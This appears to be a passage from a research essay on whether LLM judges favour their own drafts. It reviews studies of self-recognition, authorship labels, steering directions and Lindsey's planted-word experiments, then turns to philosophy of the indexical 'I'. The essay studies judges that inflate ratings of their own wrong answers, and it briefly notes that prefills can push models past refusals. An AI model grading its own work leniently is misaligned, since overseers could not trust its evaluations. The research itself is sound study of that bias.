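The medical chatbot produced the largest difference. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered version at 4.77 and a Gemini-powered version at 4.61. When assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. That 0.55-point gap is about 9% of the scale's range, and many of the other gaps were under a quarter of a point. Because the models' ratings varied so little, even small gaps often determined which option was rated higher. If two ratings were chosen at random and compared, the option linked to the assigned identity would win about 66% of the time.

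None of the 72 experiments asked a model to judge a draft. The candidate and the products were connected with a model, but that model was not said to have written anything. A natural extension would be to tell GPT-4o that it is Gemini and then show it an essay labelled "written by Gemini". Until someone does this, the results are only indirect evidence about authorship labels.

### Recognising text without a label

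A name assigned to the judge can't make it favour an unlabelled draft, because nothing connects the draft with that name. To favour the draft, the judge would have to recognise the text as its own or prefer some feature of it.

Panickssery and colleagues tested recognition and preference separately. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. Each model then received one of its own summaries alongside one by a person or another model and had to identify its own. In separate queries, it had to choose which summary was better.

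All three models recognised their own summaries more than half the time. GPT-4 was right in 73.5% of cases, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When the models were given one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even those it had written.

Other tests give different results. In an earlier experiment with short fables, which Panickssery and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, according to the literature review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). The models they tested picked the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it.

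If a model answers "Which of these did you write?" by picking the text it rates higher, its answers will match its preferences even if it cannot recognise its own writing, so the match alone does not show that recognition causes preference.

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether this would make the models prefer those summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised summaries correctly more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was roughly linear. Training on one of the two news collections also affected recognition and preference on the other.

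They considered two other explanations:

- Fine-tuning might have improved the summaries, which would justify a stronger preference for them. But the judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to the new ones.
- Fine-tuning on any task might have changed the preference. They therefore trained other versions to compare length, count vowels or judge readability, and some to give fixed or random answers. These models fell on the same line as the ones trained in recognition.

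The second result suggests that the relation is not specific to recognition training, but it also means that recognition and preference can change together without training on either. A third factor could be responsible. Before fine-tuning, reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-3.5's preference 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. A model that chooses by position will average close to 0.5 on both measures. Training that makes its choices depend more on the texts could move both scores away from 0.5 without either causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove a causal link.

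The false-label test is also offered as evidence that a model prefers a summary because it recognises it as its own. If so, a label naming the model as the author should have the same effect as recognition. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both switched their preferences when the labels were swapped, but Llama 2 showed no clear difference. The switch doesn't show that recognition caused the preference when there were no labels.

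### What Llama 3 recognises

A model can pass a recognition test using clues that have little to do with knowing its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) checked for several such clues in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They tested Llama 3 8B on summaries, answers about Wikipedia articles and continuations of documents. (Nina Panickssery is a different researcher from Arjun Panickssery, who led the study of news summaries.)

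The model identified its own texts partly by their length, since they were usually longer than the alternatives. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from that of people, but it largely lost the ability to tell it from that of other chat models.

Another possible clue is how predictable the text is to the model. The usual measure is perplexity,

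$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each of the $T$ tokens after reading the ones before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. For the document continuations, the model's own version had a lower perplexity than the human version in 99% of pairs, so a model that always claimed the more predictable text would have scored almost perfectly. Llama 3 did not do this. The correlation between relative perplexity and its choices was close to zero for human texts and never above 0.16 for any source.

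When the model saw one text at a time, it could again tell its own texts from human ones on three of the four collections, with accuracies of 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8%. Its accuracy on the fourth, 52.3%, was not significantly better than chance. The base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned its own style during this later training, when it was exposed to its own outputs. The length results give this some support. Both versions used length to tell the texts apart, but the base model wrongly attributed the longer ones to someone else, while the chat model correctly attributed them to itself. Cutting the texts may therefore have removed a real cue that the chat model used to recognise its own writing.

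The model still failed to distinguish its own text from other chat models' text, so it may only be detecting the style of chat assistants and labelling any text in that style as its own. When a judge compares an AI draft with a human one, this could have the same effect as recognising its own work, but it would not explain why a judge favours its own patch over another model's.

### Bias or poor judgement

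A judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where they could check which answer was correct. They could then tell whether a model rightly preferred its own correct answer or preferred its own wrong one.

But preferring a wrong answer is not necessarily favouritism either, because the judge may struggle to assess any answer to that question. The correction in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and ask again. For question $x$, the difference is

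$$\Delta(x)=s(x,\text{own wrong answer})-s(x,\text{other wrong answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge chooses that answer over the same reference answer. If the judge is just confused by the question, $\Delta$ should average about zero. On subjective tasks, a worse answer takes the place of a wrong one.

The tests covered 37,448 pairs, 16 models and reruns of four earlier experiments. The reduction of roughly 90% mentioned earlier is an average, and the results varied widely:

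| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval (general requests) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

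Some judges remain substantially biased. In the MMLU tests, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's excess is more than a third of its original score. Larger models also tended to retain more self-preference.

On the news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones. This weakens the best-known example of self-preference, but it does not fully replace the original experiment. The comparisons used only 59 and 104 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which were inferior. The test also leaves out summaries of equal quality, which are the clearest cases for the usual definition of self-preference.

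Some of the paper's figures conflict. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the text gives a drop from 49% to 3.2%, while the table gives 39.1% to 6.8%. Both support the same conclusion about that model, but small differences between models are less reliable than they appear.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed another explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. As Lehr and colleagues summarise it, models may prefer text that is familiar to them, including their own. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 did not use perplexity to identify its own writing, but this doesn't refute the explanation, because they asked who had written the text, not which text was better.

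Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide authorship by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers. If a judge recognises its own writing by surface features, this should weaken its preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied its correction to the same reading-comprehension task. After the correction, only Llama 4 Scout still showed an excess preference for its own wrong answers (6.5 points), while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did not (−6.5 and −7.6 points). Disguising the author can't remove a bias that was not there, so it would be best to test this method on judges that still show self-preference after the correction.

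### An internal direction for claiming authorship

All these experiments infer recognition from a model's answers. Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for it in Llama 3's internal activity. They used 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly identified both its own text and the human one. They subtracted the model's average activity on the human texts from its average activity on its own texts, then removed the part associated with answering "yes" or "no", choosing "A" or "B", and using words such as "I" or "she". The result is a direction, like the conversational-role direction in the error-correction experiments, except that here every text was in the user's turn.

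Adding this direction in the middle layers could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any. With the direction added, Llama 3 claimed to have written a news passage about election lawsuits that it had previously attributed to a journalist. On an unrelated yes-or-no question, adding the direction had no effect and subtracting it had a modest one, so the direction did not just make the model more likely to agree.

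The researchers ran two further tests of whether the direction affects the model when nobody adds it. When they removed the direction completely, the share of texts that the model claimed as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%. They also changed the model's activity only while it was reading a text, not while it was answering. This changed which of two texts it picked as its own, so the direction can affect how the model processes a text as well as what it reports.

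Without intervention, the direction's activity during reading only weakly predicted whether the model would claim one of its own texts. Its correlation with the probability of a claim was about 0.1, which accounts for around 1% of the variation. Cheerful, conversational texts activated the direction most, and unpleasant or technical texts activated it least. This pattern again resembles the typical style of an assistant more than the style of one particular model.

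Ackerman and Panickssery did not ask the model to rate the texts' quality, so we don't know whether a model that claims a text because of this direction would also judge it more leniently. This would be straightforward to test by asking the model for a rating instead of asking about authorship.

### Disowning a planted word

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied whether a model's claim to have meant a word depends on its internal activity before that word appeared. The model reads a sentence and has to reply with the first word that comes to mind. The experimenter prefills the reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. Claude models usually call it an accident.

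In the key condition, Lindsey added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence. The transcript was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. There were three checks:

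- Adding the pattern for an unrelated word tested whether any disturbance would make the model accept the planted word. The effect depended on a match between the two.
- Adding the correct pattern after the word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence tested whether the added pattern had overwritten what it read.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other Claude models. It also depended on changing the right layers, which in Opus 4.1 were slightly over halfway through the model. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. In a separate test of whether a model could notice and name an added concept, the two best models succeeded only about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

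These results suggest that the model compares the planted word with what it had been preparing to say. But it might instead work out from scratch what it would have said, and the added pattern could make "bread" seem a more natural response to the sentence. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range and does not claim to have identified the exact mechanism. The experiment also used very few prompts, and the added patterns may carry meanings other than the intended word.

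Claude's developers train it to resist prefills, which are words that users write into its turn, because they can get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Disowning a strange word might therefore be a narrow skill learned for that purpose. This could also help explain why Lindsey's results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, in which several open models claimed texts simply because they were in the assistant's turn. Lindsey used words that clearly did not fit and asked whether the model had meant them, while Li and colleagues asked only who had written the message.

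If the model compares a text with its own earlier internal state, that could explain why lenient ratings were concentrated on patches that the judge had really written. A planted patch would fit that state less well, even in the same position. But Lindsey tested single words picked at random, whereas a patch contains hundreds of tokens, many of which another model might also have chosen. The comparison would also measure fit rather than origin, so it would not identify another model's patch as foreign if the patch exactly matched what the judge was about to write.

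## What would count as treating a draft as one's own

A model may label a text as its own because of where the text appears in the transcript, deny producing a word that an experimenter inserted, or give a higher score because the prompt contains the word "your". All three behaviours can look like treating a text as one's own, but they require different abilities.

### Four achievements

- The model repeats that it wrote the text. If the prompt includes "you wrote this essay" and the user later asks who wrote it, the model can answer "I did" just by turning "you" into "I".
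- The model reacts to the word "your". Its score changes when the word appears, as it did for the judges that Chae and colleagues tested. A model can do this without ever claiming to be the author.
- The model links the text to itself through information that the label did not supply, such as its style. It can then identify its text without a label, or resist a false one.
- The model represents the mental state from which the text came, such as an intention to end on a joke or a doubt about one step of a proof.

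Self-attribution requires more than repeating or reacting to a label, so it is not enough for a model to say it wrote a draft or to give that draft a higher score. It is disputed whether self-attribution also requires representing a past mental state. An author may recognise an old essay by its style without remembering what they were thinking when they wrote it.

A draft's position in the transcript is a borderline case. In an experiment it works like a label, because a prefill can fake it as easily as a sentence can misstate who wrote the draft. But in ordinary use the assistant's turn does contain what the model wrote, and a model that relies on position is doing much the same as a person who relies on their signature to recognize their own work.

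### "Claude wrote this" and "I wrote this"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter to find the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and checked his own cart only when he realised that he was the shopper.

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when, or where. Perry argues that no name or description can replace it in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in this Safeway" has the same problem. It might also be false of him, if he had shaved and gone to another shop, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

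The label "Claude wrote this" gives a judge model information about Claude. To treat the text as its own, the model also needs something equivalent to "I am Claude", which it may lack, as GPT-4o seemed to when no system prompt named it. The label "you wrote this" could still fail to make a model connect the text to anything else it represents about itself, even if the model reacts to the word "you". This label seems to avoid only the first problem, since "you" refers to whoever is reading.

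Perry's solution is to separate what a person believes from the state they are in when they believe it. People who are ready to say "I am making a mess" each have a belief about a different person, but they are all in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. We can therefore identify the state by its effects on behaviour. Perry also treats readiness to say the sentence as evidence of the state, but only for "articulate sincere adults". Saying the sentence is poor evidence that a model is in that state if the model may have copied it from its prompt.

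A judge that treats a draft as its own might look for the same mistake in other work from the same conversation. It might also give less weight to its own agreement with the draft, since authors finding their own argument convincing is little evidence that it is sound. That would make the judge stricter. A judge can therefore treat a draft as its own without being more lenient, and a change in score is only one of the effects worth measuring.

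Some philosophers deny that "I" has a special role in explaining action. They compare Perry's case with waiting for Jones at an airport, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* entry. I will signal to a man only if I believe that he is Jones, just as Perry will stop only if he believes that he is the shopper. Both cases need a belief about identity, so Perry's does not seem special. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that acting does not generally require taking account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some indexicals are essential in the sense he originally meant.

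This dispute matters less for the experiments than it might seem, because even if the critics are right, the judge must still connect the draft's author with itself. The critics deny only that this connection needs a special first-person form, so an ordinary name might be enough if it guided the judge's behaviour in the right way.

### Errors about who the author is

A judge can also wrongly identify a text as its own. In *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (1968), the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described errors through misidentification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone makes such an error when they know that $a$ has some property and conclude that $b$ has it because they mistakenly believe that $a$ is $b$. In a tangle of bodies, for example, I might see a broken arm and mistake it for mine. But if I feel a pain in the ordinary way, it makes no sense to wonder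 whether the pain is someone else's.

Whether this kind of error is possible depends on the grounds for the judgement as well as its content. If I overhear my analyst say "Smith is jealous", I may wrongly think the analyst means me. If I judge by introspection that I am jealous, I can't make that error, although I might still mistake some other feeling for jealousy.

A claim of authorship based on a label, a position or a style can be wrong about who the author is. Even if the label is false, the judge is still right that someone wrote the text. Llama 3 may have made this kind of error by relying on style, since it could barely distinguish its own writing from that of other chat models.

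A model with access to the internal state that produced a text would have a different kind of evidence that it wrote the text, closer to introspection. This evidence could mislead it too; Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted a planted word as intentional after Lindsey altered the model's earlier activity. People can also be wrong about whether they wrote an old draft, so requiring a model's claims to be immune to such errors would be too strict. Asking what evidence the claims are based on is more useful.

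### What the four readings predict

The opening section gave four readings of a label effect: the author's reputation, accommodation of the user, a habit tied to conversational role, and self-attribution. The table shows what each one predicts when an experimenter makes one change and keeps everything else as similar as possible. The predictions assume that self-attribution affects the rating, without assuming whether it raises or lowers it. The last column lists readings that can predict the same result.

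| Change | Reputation | Accommodation | Role habit | Self-attribution | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's text gets the false label "yours" | Shift if the label implies a better or worse author | Shift if the user seems to want one | No shift | Shift if the judge accepts the label | All except role habit |
| The text gets an invented name, which is also the judge's assigned name | No shift | No shift if the user seems neutral | No shift | Shift if the judge connects the two names | All except self-attribution |
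| The user claims the text | Shift if the judge expects users to write well or badly | More favourable | No shift | No shift | Role habit and self-attribution; sometimes reputation and accommodation |
| The text moves from the user's turn to the assistant's | No shift if the prompt names the author both times | No shift if the user seems to want the same thing | Shift for any text | Shift for any text, or only for the judge's own | Role habit and self-attribution based on position |
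| Another model's equally good text replaces the judge's own | No shift | No shift | No shift | Shift if the judge can tell them apart | All four, if it cannot |

Putting a false authorship label on a draft is one of the easiest changes to make, but a shift in the rating is consistent with three of the readings. An invented name is more informative because it has no reputation of its own. Lehr and colleagues used one, Kingo, but they measured word associations rather than judgements of drafts.

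To apply this to drafts, an experimenter could tell the judge that it is Kingo, then present one essay as Kingo's and another as a second invented model's. Both essays would be in the user's turn, and the user would express no preference. Swapping the names would rule out quality as the reason for any difference in ratings. In another condition, the system prompt would say "You are not Kingo", to check whether the judge favours any name mentioned there. If the judge rated the essays labelled as Kingo's differently only when told that it was Kingo, it would have combined "Kingo wrote this" with something equivalent to "I am Kingo", which is the kind of connection Perry was missing in the supermarket.

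Even so, the prompt would have supplied both pieces of information. The result would show more than a reaction to the word "your", but it would not show that the model can identify a text as its own without being told. No experiment that changes only what the prompt says about authorship can show that.

Moving the text between turns is most informative when the experimenter also changes the actual source. Let $R(t,s)$ be the average rating of texts from source $s$ in turn $t$. The difference between the two effects of moving the text is

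$$I=\bigl[R(\text{assistant},\text{own})-R(\text{user},\text{own})\bigr]-\bigl[R(\text{assistant},\text{other})-R(\text{user},\text{other})\bigr].$$

Suppose the move raises the judge's ratings of its own patches from 4 to 6, but its ratings of another model's patches only from 4 to 4.2. Then $I=2-0.2=1.8$. A role habit that treats all text alike predicts $I=0$. Self-attribution predicts a nonzero $I$ if the judge recognises its own patches, but zero if the judge accepts everything in the assistant's turn as its own. A result of zero would therefore count against recognition, but not against self-attribution in general.

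### When the actual source makes no difference

Chae and colleagues found that the label "your own" had almost the same effect whether or not the judge had chosen the set of story constraints. One could argue that the judges were therefore only responding to the prompt, because if they had treated the sets as their own, the label should have had a larger effect on sets they had chosen.

But people can accept false information about what they wrote. Suppose an editor shows a columnist an unsigned paragraph from twenty years ago and tells her it is hers. She doesn't remember it, but it sounds plausible, so she believes the editor and defends the paragraph against criticism. She is treating it as her own even though someone else wrote it. In Perry's terms, she is in the state that "I wrote this" describes, and her belief is false.

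The reasoning study by Trouche and colleagues gives this reply some experimental support, since many people in it believed that their own argument was someone else's. However, most false labels in the model experiments do the reverse and present someone else's draft as the model's own.

Khullar and colleagues compare models' leniency with choice-supportive bias and with commitment bias, people's tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because they started it. Neither comparison supports the reply, because in both biases the person really did make the choice or start the action.

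The reply also shows only that the judges might have taken the sets to be their own. The columnist would resist if the paragraph defended a view she had always hated, because she knows things that could conflict with what the editor says. The judges of the story constraints may have had no such information. If so, we should expect the actual source to make no difference to a judge, whether it believes the label or just reacts to the word "your".

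A better test would use texts that the judge can classify reliably. The experimenter would first ask the judge whether it wrote each unlabelled text, then have it rate the same texts with false labels in new conversations. If "you wrote this" raised the scores just as much for texts that the judge had consistently classified as not its own, sensitivity to the wording would be the better explanation. If the label lost most of its effect on those texts, the judge would be weighing it against other evidence of authorship, as the columnist does.

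### When the actual source does make a difference

Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that moving a patch into the assistant's turn raised its rating mainly when the judge had written the patch. A judge that responds differently to its own work may seem to be treating that work as its own.

But a judge might also favour its own patch because the text is familiar, or because the model makes the same mistake again while judging. Either effect would make ratings depend on the actual source, even if the model doesn't connect the patch with itself.

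These explanations explain a simple preference better than they explain the quantity $I$. Moving a patch to another turn doesn't change which model wrote it or what mistakes it contains, so familiarity and repeated error should affect the ratings in both turns. To produce a positive $I$, they would have to affect the ratings more in the assistant's turn. That could happen if, as suggested earlier, position mainly influences a judge that is already unsure.

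The earlier test compares patches that leave the judge equally unsure. An experimenter could extend it by also choosing patches that the judge finds equally predictable. If $I$ remained clearly positive, the judge would be responding to something other than uncertainty or predictability that distinguishes its own work. This would be good evidence of a link that does not depend on the label, though the judge might still not represent the patch as its own.

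In one of Perry's examples, mirrors at the ends of the counter show him his own reflection, and he takes it for the messy shopper on the other side. He points and says "he is making a mess". His belief is about the right person, but it makes him speed up instead of stopping. Similarly, a judge could respond specifically to text it wrote without representing itself as the author.

Who actually wrote a draft therefore doesn't determine whether a judge treats it as its own. The columnist treats another person's paragraph as hers, and Perry fails to recognise himself in the mirror. A judge treats a draft as its own when it connects the text's author with itself and that connection affects what it does next.

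### Higher-order theories of consciousness

Even a judge that makes this connection need not be conscious of anything. Higher-order theories are meant to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious mental states. For example, a driver whose mind wanders still sees the road well enough to avoid obstacles, but may not be aware of seeing it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, all such theories start from the idea that a state is conscious only if the person in it is in some way aware of it. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, explain this awareness by other mental states that represent one as being in that state. In David Rosenthal's version, a state becomes conscious when it causes a thought of the form "I am in this state". That thought is usually not conscious itself, so there need not be an endless series of further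 thoughts.

Attributing a text to oneself does not meet this condition, because a text is not a mental state. "I wrote this argument" describes a relation between an author and a text, not a mental state of the kind the theory requires, such as presently doubting the argument. I can know that I wrote a letter without being aware of any state that led to it. Even a model that accurately represented the intention behind an earlier draft would be representing a past state, which would not make any present state conscious.

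The thought must also arise without conscious inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* entry, a patient works out from a session with a psychiatrist that he has an unconscious desire to kill his boss. The desire may remain unconscious because he learned of it by conscious inference. A model that learns from its prompt that it intended a joke seems to be in a similar position.

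However, Rosenthal excludes only conscious inference, and allows a state to become conscious through unconscious interpretation of one's own behaviour. This requirement is hard to apply to a language model, because to decide whether one of its inferences was conscious, we would first need to know whether the model is conscious at all, which the theory was supposed to help us determine.

The most relevant evidence would be an internal representation of the model's present state, such as its doubt about a step, that depends on the state itself rather than on words about it. Researchers would need to change the doubt without changing the transcript and check whether the representation changes too. They would also need to find that the model represents the doubt as its own, and not just that the step is doubtful. Lindsey's experiment with planted words comes closer to this than a label experiment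 does, because it changed the model's internal activity rather than the transcript, but it concerned a past intention, not a present state.

Accurate monitoring would not be enough either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes higher-order awareness from metacognition, the ability to monitor and assess what one knows. People sometimes stop thinking about a problem and the solution comes to mind later, so they must have monitored some steps without being aware of them. A model could similarly adjust its confidence to match its errors without representing itself as being in any state.

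Evidence that a model met the higher-order condition would support consciousness only if some higher-order theory is correct and the model's internal states count as mental states. Both assumptions are controversial. First-order theories, such as those that identify consciousness with making information widely available for processing, don't require higher-order awareness. Peter Carruthers, who developed a leading version of the higher-order theory, now defends a first-order theory.

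### The functional view

On the opposing view, a judge can treat a draft as its own without being conscious and without representing the mental state that produced the draft. Researchers who study how a judge uses information about authorship may only need to know whether the model has a functional self-model, a representation that gathers information about the model and guides its behaviour accordingly.

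The philosopher Gareth Evans gives some support for this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared thoughts about "I" with thoughts about "here". Each kind of thought has distinctive inputs, which are the ways we learn about ourselves or our location, and distinctive outputs, which include its effects on action. For a language model judging a draft, the inputs might include labels, positions and style, and the outputs might include claims of authorship, ratings and offers to revise.

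Ordinary cases of authorship also support this view. People identify their old drafts by file names, signatures and handwriting, then correct or defend them without recalling what they were thinking when they wrote them. It would be odd to say they are not treating the drafts as their own. If a file name is enough for people, a model can legitimately identify a draft as its own because it appears in the assistant's turn.

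Correctly labelling a draft as one's own may not be enough to count as treating it that way. In a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, everyone has a different name printed on their chest and the same letter "A" printed on the inside of their wrist. People use the chest names to report what others do and "A" to report their own actions. Each person's "A" always refers to that person, yet they might still treat themselves exactly as they treat everyone else. A chat model could similarly learn to say "I wrote this" about anything in the assistant's turn without otherwise treating that text differently.

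A defender of the functional view can reply that these people lack only the usual connections with behaviour. If learning that "A" had spilled the sugar made the speaker check their own cart, "A" would work much like "I". Philosophers who think that self-consciousness can't be analysed functionally could still accept this as an account of what a judge does with a draft.

On the functional view, a change in one rating is still not enough to count as treating a draft as one's own. A judge that adds 0.4 points whenever it reads "your" has one input and one output, which is hardly a self-model. The evidence would be stronger if different cues led to the same internal representation, and that representation affected several kinds of behaviour. The methods from the experiments on internal activity could test this. Li and colleagues changed whether models claimed to have written a message, and Tsui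 changed how often they corrected an error, but neither tested whether one representation controls both. If a single edit changed a model's claims of authorship, its ratings and its willingness to revise, but not its answers to unrelated questions, a shared self-model would be a better explanation than a separate habit for each.
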